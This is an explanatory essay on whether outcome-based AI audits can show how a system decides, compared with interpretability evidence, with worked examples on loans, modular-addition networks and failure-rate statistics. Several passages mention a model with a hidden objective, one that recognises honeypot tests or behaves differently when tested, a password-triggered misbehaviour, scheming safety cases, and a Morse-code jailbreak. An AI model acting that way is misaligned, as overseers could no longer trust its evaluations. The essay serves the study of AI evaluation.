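# Outcome-based auditing and interpretability as evidence of how a system decides

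## The question and the two kinds of evidence

AI auditing is the systematic assessment of an AI system against criteria set beforehand. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list among its uses checking that an algorithm complies with the law, meets industry standards and does what its developer claims. An auditor can judge the system by its results, such as scores, error rates and behavior in tests, or can examine the computation that produces those results. The two approaches can lead to different verdicts when a system reaches good results in a way that nobody wanted.

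Suppose a bank buys a program for deciding on loans, and the program contains one of two rules. Rule A refuses applicants whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income. Rule B refuses everyone who lives in one district. The bank tries the program on the files of 200 past applicants, all of whom received loans. The 50 applicants from the district happen to be the only ones whose repayments exceeded 40% of their income, so both rules refuse the same 50 people and accept the same 150. Of the 50, 45 failed to repay, as did 5 of the 150. Either rule is therefore right in 190 of the 200 cases, or 95%.

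Further arithmetic on those 200 decisions can't show which rule was used, because both rules produce the same decisions. Under either rule, all 50 applicants from the district were refused and nobody outside it was, which looks equally like discrimination in both cases. A new applicant could reveal the difference. If a woman from the district applied for a loan whose repayments would take 25% of her income, rule A would approve it and rule B would refuse it.

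The rule inside the program is its decision procedure, the computation that takes a system from an input to an output. The intended procedure is the one the designers or users want, here presumably rule A. An outcome-based audit uses only the system's outputs and measured results. It relies on behavioural evidence, which comes from what a system does or says, including any reasons it gives for its decisions. Mechanistic evidence comes from reading the internal computation, or from altering part of it and observing what changes. An auditor who opens the program and finds a line comparing repayments with income has mechanistic evidence for rule A without running the program on any applicants. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, and warn that two models may produce identical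 outputs from identical inputs through radically different computations.

Behavioural evidence can be much richer than a score. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues for tests that look at the strategy, because several strategies can earn the same reward, or even the same whole set of rewards. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn gives an example that shows how much the choice of test matters. An imaginary box transmits English words in Morse code as electrical spikes. A double spike normally comes before a single one, and the order reverses only after a certain pair of long-short signals, because English spelling follows the rule "i before e except after c". Somebody could write a computer model that reproduces this pattern perfectly and still know next to nothing about how the box works. If the box has German to transmit, the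 pattern disappears. An observer can discover this without opening the box, by changing the conditions in which it works, just as the new loan applicant changes the conditions for the bank.

### Access, weights and activations

An auditor's access to a system is distinct from the evidence the audit produces. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take their terms for access from software security. Black-box access is permission to design inputs, submit them and study the outputs, which is all an ordinary chatbot user has. White-box access adds permission to inspect and alter the internals. Grey-box access covers the range between the two. Casper and colleagues add a fourth category, outside-the-box access, for material about how the developer built and tested the system, including training data, source code, documentation and the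 findings of internal evaluations.

A bank with black-box access can invent the applicant with the 25% repayments and submit her file. A bank that has only the record of 200 past decisions has less than black-box access, because it can't submit new files. White-box access doesn't always lead to mechanistic evidence. An auditor might use it to fine-tune a model (train it a little further) to try to bring out a dormant harmful ability, then observe only the outputs. Those outputs are behavioural evidence, even though the auditor needed access to the internals to get them.

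There are good arguments for testing from outside. Cen and Alur argue that black-box evidence definitively belongs to the system under audit, that gathering it takes fewer resources, and that one standard test works across different algorithms. An auditor can use the same invented applicant to test rule A, rule B, or whatever the bank buys to replace them. Cen and Alur also grant that such audits have blind spots, including the developers' intentions. Casper and colleagues raise a problem closer to the loan case, which is that a system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. How much access auditors should have by right is both a legal and a technical dispute.

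Opening the program is easy if it holds rule A in a line of code. Most current AI systems are neural networks and hold no such line. The smallest possible network for the bank's task would work as follows. Let *r* be the share of income that repayments would take, and let *d* be 1 for people from the district and 0 for everyone else. The network computes

*w*₁ × *r* + *w*₂ × *d*

and refuses the loan when the sum exceeds 0.4. The two multipliers are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every applicant. The sum is an activation, a number that the network computes while processing one particular input. With *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0 the network is rule A, and with *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1 it is rule B. For the woman with *r* = 0.25 and *d* = 1 the activation is 0.25 in the first case, which means a loan, and 1 in the second, which means a refusal. An auditor with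 white-box access can tell the two apart by reading *w*₂. Setting *w*₂ to zero and running the 200 files again works too: under rule A nothing changes, and under rule B all 200 people get their loans.

A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody has labelled the quantities inside it *r* and *d*. People design the training procedure, but according to Barez and colleagues, this specifies how a model learns, not what it learns. Single neurons (units of the network) often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, a property known as polysemanticity, so an auditor can't rely on finding one neuron for each concept. Some of the concepts a network uses may also have no human name. An auditor can therefore have access to every number in the network without knowing the rule.

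Finding the district in the activations would not settle the matter either, because the decision may not depend on it. In the small network under rule A, *d* is present but the network multiplies it by zero. For this reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates evidence that a model encodes information from evidence that the information causally affects what the model does. The second kind is stronger but, for claims about machine cognition, scarcer. Most of the evidence for those claims is behavioural, and for agents, meaning models that act over many steps, evidence from their internals is mostly missing.

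### Three senses of the intended procedure

Someone who asks whether a system decides "in the intended way" may want to know whether it runs the intended algorithm, relies on the right features of the case, or pursues the right aim.

The strictest demand is that two systems use the same algorithm. Suppose one program divides repayments by income and compares the quotient with 0.4, while another multiplies income by 0.4 and compares the product with the repayments. They agree about every applicant who has an income, so no number of such test files would distinguish them. In Pylyshyn's own example, computers and schoolchildren get the same answers in arithmetic, but the computers use binary operations that the children never learned. This difference matters to Pylyshyn because he wants to explain how people think. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) shares that concern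 and cautions that a model may match human behaviour while relying on different internal computations. The difference does not matter to a bank. Timing can also provide some evidence of a system's algorithm from outside, as when a calculator takes longer over the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast.

Most audits of the loan kind are about features. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. No test on new pictures of the same kind can distinguish these rules.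 The network had learned to use position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not the intended basis for it.

They concede that the intended basis is "in the eye of the beholder". This is also true of the loans, where the bank's policy or the law, rather than anything in the 200 files, makes the district the wrong basis for a decision. The claim that a program relies on the right features is also less specific than the claim that it runs a given algorithm, since the dividing program and the multiplying program both rely on repayments and income.

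Aims become relevant when a system chooses its actions in pursuit of something. The standard example is an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how such an agent can still play competently but head for the wrong place when the coin is moved. The reward was correctly specified. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level, which had coincided with collecting the coin during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the behaviour there can be viewed as carrying out that goal. The same behaviour may therefore be consistent with several goals.

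Evidence that is sufficient for one of these senses can be insufficient for another. If the bank handed its lending to an AI agent, auditors might change only the district in a thousand files and find that no decision changes. They might then vary the repayments and find that the decisions flip at 40%. This would be good evidence about which features the agent uses. It would not show whether the agent divides or multiplies, which does not matter, or what the agent's aim is, which might. An agent that aimed to pass the bank's reviews would apply the 40% rule just as faithfully for as long as the reviews continued. Conversely, a human loan officer may sincerely want people to borrow only what they can repay but use the wrong feature, applying rule B because they believe the district is a reliable sign of trouble.

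### Claims of presence and claims of absence

One pair of files is enough to show that a program has rule B's bias, if the two applicants differ only in their district and the program accepts one and refuses the other. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task shows conclusively that a model can do at least that much. But a claim that a program never takes the district into account, or that a model cannot write a working cyberattack, also covers all the inputs that nobody has tried.

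In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test every input to a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, so at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that the only hope of demonstrating correctness was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box.

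When an AI system fails a test, the fault may also lie with the tester. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of software flaw) in one security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies it with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the 5% figure was a valid lower bound on its ability but far too low as an upper bound.

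Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states this asymmetry as a theorem about which inputs each party can tell apart. A student who knows more French than the examiner, and knows the limits of the examiner's French, can answer as if the two were equals. A student who knows less will, given enough questions, confuse two words that the examiner can distinguish. Passing therefore puts a lower limit on the student's ability but no upper limit, unless the student cooperates. The theorem covers only the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary for a skill but not all of it. It also assumes that the examinee can give any pattern of answers that its distinctions permit, even one that a real model could not work out.

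Tests that find nothing still have some value. If a program wrongly refused 1.5% of applicants, the chance that 200 randomly chosen files would contain no wrongful refusal is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result on 200 files is therefore fair evidence that the fault rate is below 1.5% among similar applicants. This is enough for many everyday faults. It is much weaker evidence against a hidden objective, an aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose when asked, because the sample may lack the very situations in which such an aim matters. Barnett and Thiergart discuss "honeypots", staged situations in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. If the model does harm, something is wrong with it, but if it doesn't, it may be well-behaved or may have recognised the test.

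Developers do make claims of absence. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by six reviewers, praised the safety case's clarity and found that it depended heavily on behavioural evaluations. It said the relevant question was how strongly passing or failing particular tasks supported the claim of inability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after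 its release.

Barez and colleagues name verifying the absence of a capability as one of the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed. In the two-weight network, these methods can verify absence conclusively because the auditor can read the whole network. If *w*₂ is zero, the district makes no difference to any applicant, past or future. In a large model, an analysis may identify one computation that contributes to a behaviour and miss others, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. An incomplete analysis can show that a mechanism exists, but it is poor evidence that no other mechanism does.

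### The two questions

Can results alone establish that a system decides in the intended way? The loan example shows that the answer varies by case. It depends on what the auditor means by "intended", whether the claim is that something is present or absent, and whether the auditor may choose the inputs.

The other question is whether the two kinds of evidence can be compared on one scale. A score of 95% and a partial account of how some components of a network interact have no common unit, but someone deciding whether to release a model may have both and must give each some weight. The philosopher Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that there are hard limits to what behaviour can show about intelligence, and that researchers should stop chasing high scores and uncover mechanisms. This is a view about which evidence to seek, and it leaves open how much a given piece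 of either kind is worth. One way to find out is to run an auditing game, in which investigators look for a behaviour that others have trained into a model. The organisers know the right answer, so they can give some teams access to the internals and others only the outputs, and count how often each group finds the behaviour.

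## Why a finite record of outputs fits many procedures

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by typewriter for an hour, looking up every reply in a stored list. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour, so a large team could in principle list every string in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by asking each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, it does the same with the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence. Whatever the judge typed, the conversation would be as sensible as one with Aunt Bertha. Yet Block held that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the only intelligence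 it displays is its programmers'.

Block used this construction to argue against the view that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity to respond sensibly. It is also a problem for any audit that relies on outputs alone. An audit records a finite number of inputs and the output for each. Whatever procedure produced those outputs, somebody could write another that looks up the recorded inputs in a table and follows a different rule for everything else. The two procedures would agree on every recorded input but might disagree on any other. An auditor therefore can't identify the procedure from the record alone, however long it is, because the table can always be extended to cover it.

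Even in a small case, an enormous number of rules fit the same record. Suppose the bank describes its applicants by 20 yes-or-no questions, which allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different applicants. A test on 200 of them leaves 1,048,376 untested, and a rule may accept or refuse each of those, so 2^1,048,376 rules give identical results on the test. A sane lender would adopt hardly any of them, but we infer that from what we know about lending, not from the 200 results.

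A system that has memorised its test set is a smaller version of Block's machine. If the 200 files and their correct answers were in the training data, a program could score 100% by recalling them, and the score wouldn't show how it would decide applicant 201. Block's table has an answer for everything a judge could type within the hour, but a single new question would expose a memorised test set, because it has no answer stored. Testers therefore need questions that the developer has never seen, which is why *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls for independent bodies to hold test collections under controlled access. Fresh questions rule out a table filled in beforehand, but not rule B, which has an answer for every applicant and will keep scoring well as long as the new applicants resemble the old ones.

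### Two ways of adding on a clock face

Different procedures that fit the same outputs also arise without anyone designing them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small neural networks on modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a clock it starts again after 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12. Networks with the same accuracy added by different methods, which the researchers named Clock and Pizza. Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, each number is 30° further round than the one before, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

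Clock adds the angles. 240° plus 180° is 420°, which is one full turn and another 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the dial. With the centre of the dial as the origin, 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0), so their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), inside the circle at an angle of 210°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, running from 30° to 210°. Every other answer has its own line, and the regions closest to the lines are shaped like slices of pizza. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

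The answers are the same, but the networks also produce something finer than answers. A network gives each candidate answer *c* a score and then outputs the candidate with the highest one. For the sum *a* + *b* on a 12-hour dial, the scores are

Clock: cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(15° × (*a* − *b*))| × cos(30° × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

For the correct answer, the part the formulas share equals 1, so Clock's score is always 1, while Pizza's depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

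| Sum | Clock's score for the answer 2 | Pizza's score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

Pizza fails in the last row because 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial, which lies on every line. With an odd count such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The trained network handled this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. When the researchers left a Pizza network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

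An auditor can therefore distinguish the two methods from outside, but only by seeing the scores, or the probabilities that a network derives from them, as well as the answers. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the correct answer varied among sums whose two numbers had the same difference, relative to how much it varied among all sums. The result was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network.

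The scores were so informative partly because the researchers had two worked-out candidates to compare. Some of their other networks used neither method, and a score pattern that fits Pizza would also fit any undiscovered procedure with the same scores. Clock and Pizza also may not be two separate procedures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one Pizza network it examined, neurons in one group that responded to a certain number also responded to numbers about four places away. Several such groups, with different spacings, together determine the answer, as they do in a Clock network. Whether Clock and Pizza count as one procedure or two depends on how detailed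 the description is.

### Equal scores, unequal behaviour elsewhere

Someone who only wants correct sums doesn't need to care whether a network uses Clock or Pizza, but the choice of procedure matters when rival procedures give different outputs on inputs that users will submit. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training.

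Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same pictures in the same way. The copies differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated one.

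The copies can also differ in the features they rely on. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of a language model that judges whether two sentences have similar meanings. They tested how much closer each version placed "a doctor is walking" to a sentence about a man than to one about a woman, and did the same for other professions. On the standard test, the versions' agreement with human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. An employer using one of these models to screen job applications could tell little from its standard score about whether the random seed had produced a model with a strong correlation.

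Their medical results are less clear-cut. Ten models for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina diverged more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and this was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Ten models for skin conditions varied in their accuracy on particular skin types, but for most types sampling noise could explain the variation. There was weak evidence of systematic variation for only one type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

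Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and the data determine only this difference. The values β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the textbook formula for the peak gives 30% of the population ill at once in the first case and less than 5% in the second. More data from the early weeks would do little to help a forecaster choose between them. A medical study of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two cases, because it measures *D* directly.

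Underspecification is a different problem from a shortcut that beats the intended procedure on the available data. Training would favor such a shortcut equally in every copy of the system, so an auditor who found it in one copy could expect it in the next. With underspecification, the good procedure may score just as well as the bad one, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. An audit of one copy is then weak evidence about another copy trained by the same process, even if their standard scores match to a tenth of a point.

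### The same picture from two different networks

D'Amour's models differed on some inputs, so better-chosen tests could reveal the differences. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied two networks that no test of outputs can distinguish. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its output for every input.

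The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would parent the next generation. The visitors had no set target, and one lineage produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors, until it drew a skull that looks identical to the first.

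The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers and persists to the end, so both halves of the face come largely from the same computation. The symmetry doesn't appear in the trained copy until the final layer. The researchers also varied single weights in each network. One weight in the bred network altered the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while changing a weight in the copy only smeared the image. They selected examples that showed each network at its best and also published the full set.

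*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such pairs as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. This matters to an auditor because developers intervene on models after release by fine-tuning them, and two models that agree on every input today might respond differently to the same update. Kumar and colleagues expect a network like the copy to be worse at learning new things and at handling cases with little training data.

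Kumar and colleagues have little evidence that large models have this problem. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used separate mechanisms for the same operation. Kumar and colleagues concede that such symptoms fade as models grow, but reply that the skull shows how a flawless output can come from a disordered internal structure. The reply is fair, but it means that good behaviour can't count as evidence against their hypothesis. Only work on the internals of large models could test it, and more than one explanation may fit those results too.

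### What a clean record is worth

An auditor may not need to know the procedure at all if the question is only how often the system will fail. Here statistics gives an exact answer, on certain assumptions. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

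(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This gives 1.5% for the 200 loan files, as in the earlier example, and 0.1% for 3,000 trials without a failure. A system with a 0.1% failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing every trial, not that the system is 95% likely to be safe.

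Kaur applies this rule to eight AI evaluation suites. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to these prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If a model does harm once in 100 prompts, 299 trials are enough to keep its chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. If it does harm once in 1,000, about 2,995 trials are needed, which is more than the 2,100 in the largest suite. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, since they are good evidence against common failures, though poor evidence against rare ones.

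The assumption of independence often fails because test authors tend to write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

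The bound also assumes that conditions stay the same after the test. If all the failures occur on a type of request that is common in use but nearly absent from the test, a perfect test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That difference may be appropriate, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. Comparing the benchmarks with real attacks would be more relevant, but no large public collection of real attacks exists. Conditions also change if a system behaves differently when it detects a test.

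Developers don't always publish enough for anyone to calculate the bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' documents. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Gemini listed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. None of these counts can simply be used as *n* in the formula. When a developer reports 0% without the number of trials, readers can't even check whether the figure was rounded.

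The same arithmetic applies to aviation software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures on average. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure would still be too little for a reliable estimate. Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure rate and note that a changing rate would require even more testing.

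Testing remains impractical even when testers repair the faults they find. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate had dropped as testers removed six bugs, and extended the trend to the level that aviation requires. The testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. IEC 61508, the standard for safety-critical electronics, still recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

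These waiting times depend on how many inputs the system receives. A flight controller handles ten or more a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could be tested in only 16 days at ten inputs a second. For a language model, too, the relevant count is uses rather than hours. Showing that fewer than one answer in a billion is harmful would take three billion clean trials. A popular service produces that many answers within days, but someone would have to judge each one, with an error rate well below one in a billion. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a feasible maximum. After a clean record of that length, the upper bound is still 30,000 harmful answers in a billion.

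### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some recent methods draw more information from each trial than whether it passed or failed. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that has never produced a harmful reply may still have a small probability of producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability for each prompt in a small test. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to the riskiest prompt in a much larger collection.

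The extrapolation relies on a regularity from the statistics of extreme values. Each tenfold increase in the size of a collection of prompts multiplies −log *p* by roughly the same factor, where *p* is the probability that the riskiest prompt in the collection produces harm. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces harm once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying that factor for each further tenfold increase gives an exponent of 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, or once in about 460 attempts, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, or once in about 60. A test of 1,000 prompts with one attempt at each would almost certainly have produced no harm.

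Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts understated the risk. Their largest deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, but real services handle billions of queries a day. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the forecasts don't account for changes in what users ask.

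To test a new model on realistic inputs, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and let the new model write the next reply. In a study of GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The method still depends on direct counting, so it becomes less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer.

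Other methods make rare events more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples replies from it, and gives less weight to replies that the alteration made more likely. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. The result is behavioural evidence, but an auditor needs white-box access to get it.

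*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only black-box access. The researchers divide one hard estimate into several easy ones. If they keep the worst tenth of the responses in each round and generate more prompts like the ones that led to them, after three rounds they reach a level of severity that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often a model produces extremely long output. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

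All these methods need some trace of the failure. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for ways of sampling a model's rare unwanted behaviours, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until the behaviour appears and then training a copy of the model on the examples. That training can't start until sampling has produced the behaviour. Extrapolation has a similar weakness. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular password, the risk need not rise gradually across prompts without it, and even the ten riskiest of those may give no sign of the misbehaviour.

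### How far the replies go

One reply to the underdetermination argument is that if two procedures agree on every possible input, the difference between them doesn't matter. Block accepts part of this. He argues that if Martians talked and traded with us just as other humans do, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked on different engineering principles. He objects to the stored table's particular way of producing answers, which only echoes other people's thinking. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published answer to Block, contends that even in this case the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

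An auditor can leave that dispute open. The reply is right that the bank has no reason to care whether its program divides or multiplies, but only if the procedures agree on every input, and an audit can establish agreement only on the inputs tested. As the two skulls show, even complete agreement holds only for the current model, so a developer who plans to retrain it has a reason to examine how it works internally.

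All science draws general conclusions from finite data, and nobody concludes that physics or medicine is therefore impossible. Kaur compares auditing to drug trials. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but began to require ones large enough to support the claim in question. The comparison shows that tests can establish something, but it doesn't supply the assumptions needed to generalize from a sample to a population. Medical researchers work to justify their assumptions by sampling randomly and by showing that a quick measurement predicts the outcome patients care about. They also choose experiments for which rival explanations predict different results, as the bank did with its invented applicant. An AI auditor can do the same, but an AI model is less stable than a drug, because the developer may replace it within months and the next version may reach the same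 score by a different procedure.

The remaining reply is that simple procedures are more likely than complicated ones, which is very effective against Block's machine. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, so an hour's conversation of 100 sentences would need a table of some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. That is a good answer in philosophy, but an auditor deals with machines that people have built. If a model of known size does well on far more new questions than it could store answers to, it isn't looking up whole answers. Block falls back on a hybrid of a smaller table and conversational tricks, which is harder to rule out because one trick may cover a great many questions.

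Simplicity helps much less in choosing between two simple rules. Rule B is, if anything, simpler than rule A, since it needs no arithmetic. Suppose an auditor initially thinks rule A is four times as likely as rule B. Both rules predict all 200 decisions perfectly, so after the test the auditor should still think A is four times as likely. That preference comes entirely from what the auditor already believed about banks and programmers.

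What counts as simple also depends on the machine. Zhong and colleagues' typical Clock network had a working attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates different pieces of the input to each other. Attention can multiply numbers, which Clock requires. Their typical Pizza network had its attention held constant, but Pizza needs only absolute values, which the rest of the network computes easily. A person would surely find it more natural to add two angles, as Clock does. For Geirhos's network, the position of the stars and moons was likewise easier to use than their shape. When Kumar and colleagues trained their copy of the skull, gradient descent reached the disorderly solution, although the same layout could also have produced the tidy one.

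## When the score measures something other than the goal

An AI system can also score well because the score measures the wrong thing. Suppose the bank wants to know who will repay a ten-year loan, but its files record only whether each borrower made every payment in the first year. First-year payment is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. A program could predict first-year payment perfectly from repayments and income alone and still lend to people who will default in the third year.

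A system can therefore score well and still miss the goal for two reasons. The target recorded in the data, such as first-year payment, may differ from the goal, or the system may predict the target using a shortcut, such as the district in rule B. These problems call for different tests. Testing the system on applicants whose district no longer predicts repayment would expose rule B, but it wouldn't expose the bad target if their records also stopped after a year. Following the old borrowers for ten years would reveal the late defaults, but it might not expose rule B, which would score as well as before if the late defaulters also came from the district.

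### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Picking the best of many candidates is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the bank can choose among many programs whose true accuracy, the share of all future applicants they would judge correctly, averages 85%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The bank tests each program on its own random sample of 200 files and buys the one with the highest score. At this accuracy, a sample of that size adds a chance error with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Real differences and chance therefore contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winner's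 lead over the average score is luck.

| Programs tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 93.9% | 89.4% |
| 1,000 | 96.5% | 90.7% |

A wider search finds better programs, but it also increases the gap between the winning program's score and its true performance from less than three points to almost six. This form of the problem is mild, because the bank can test the winning program again on 200 new files and get an unbiased estimate.

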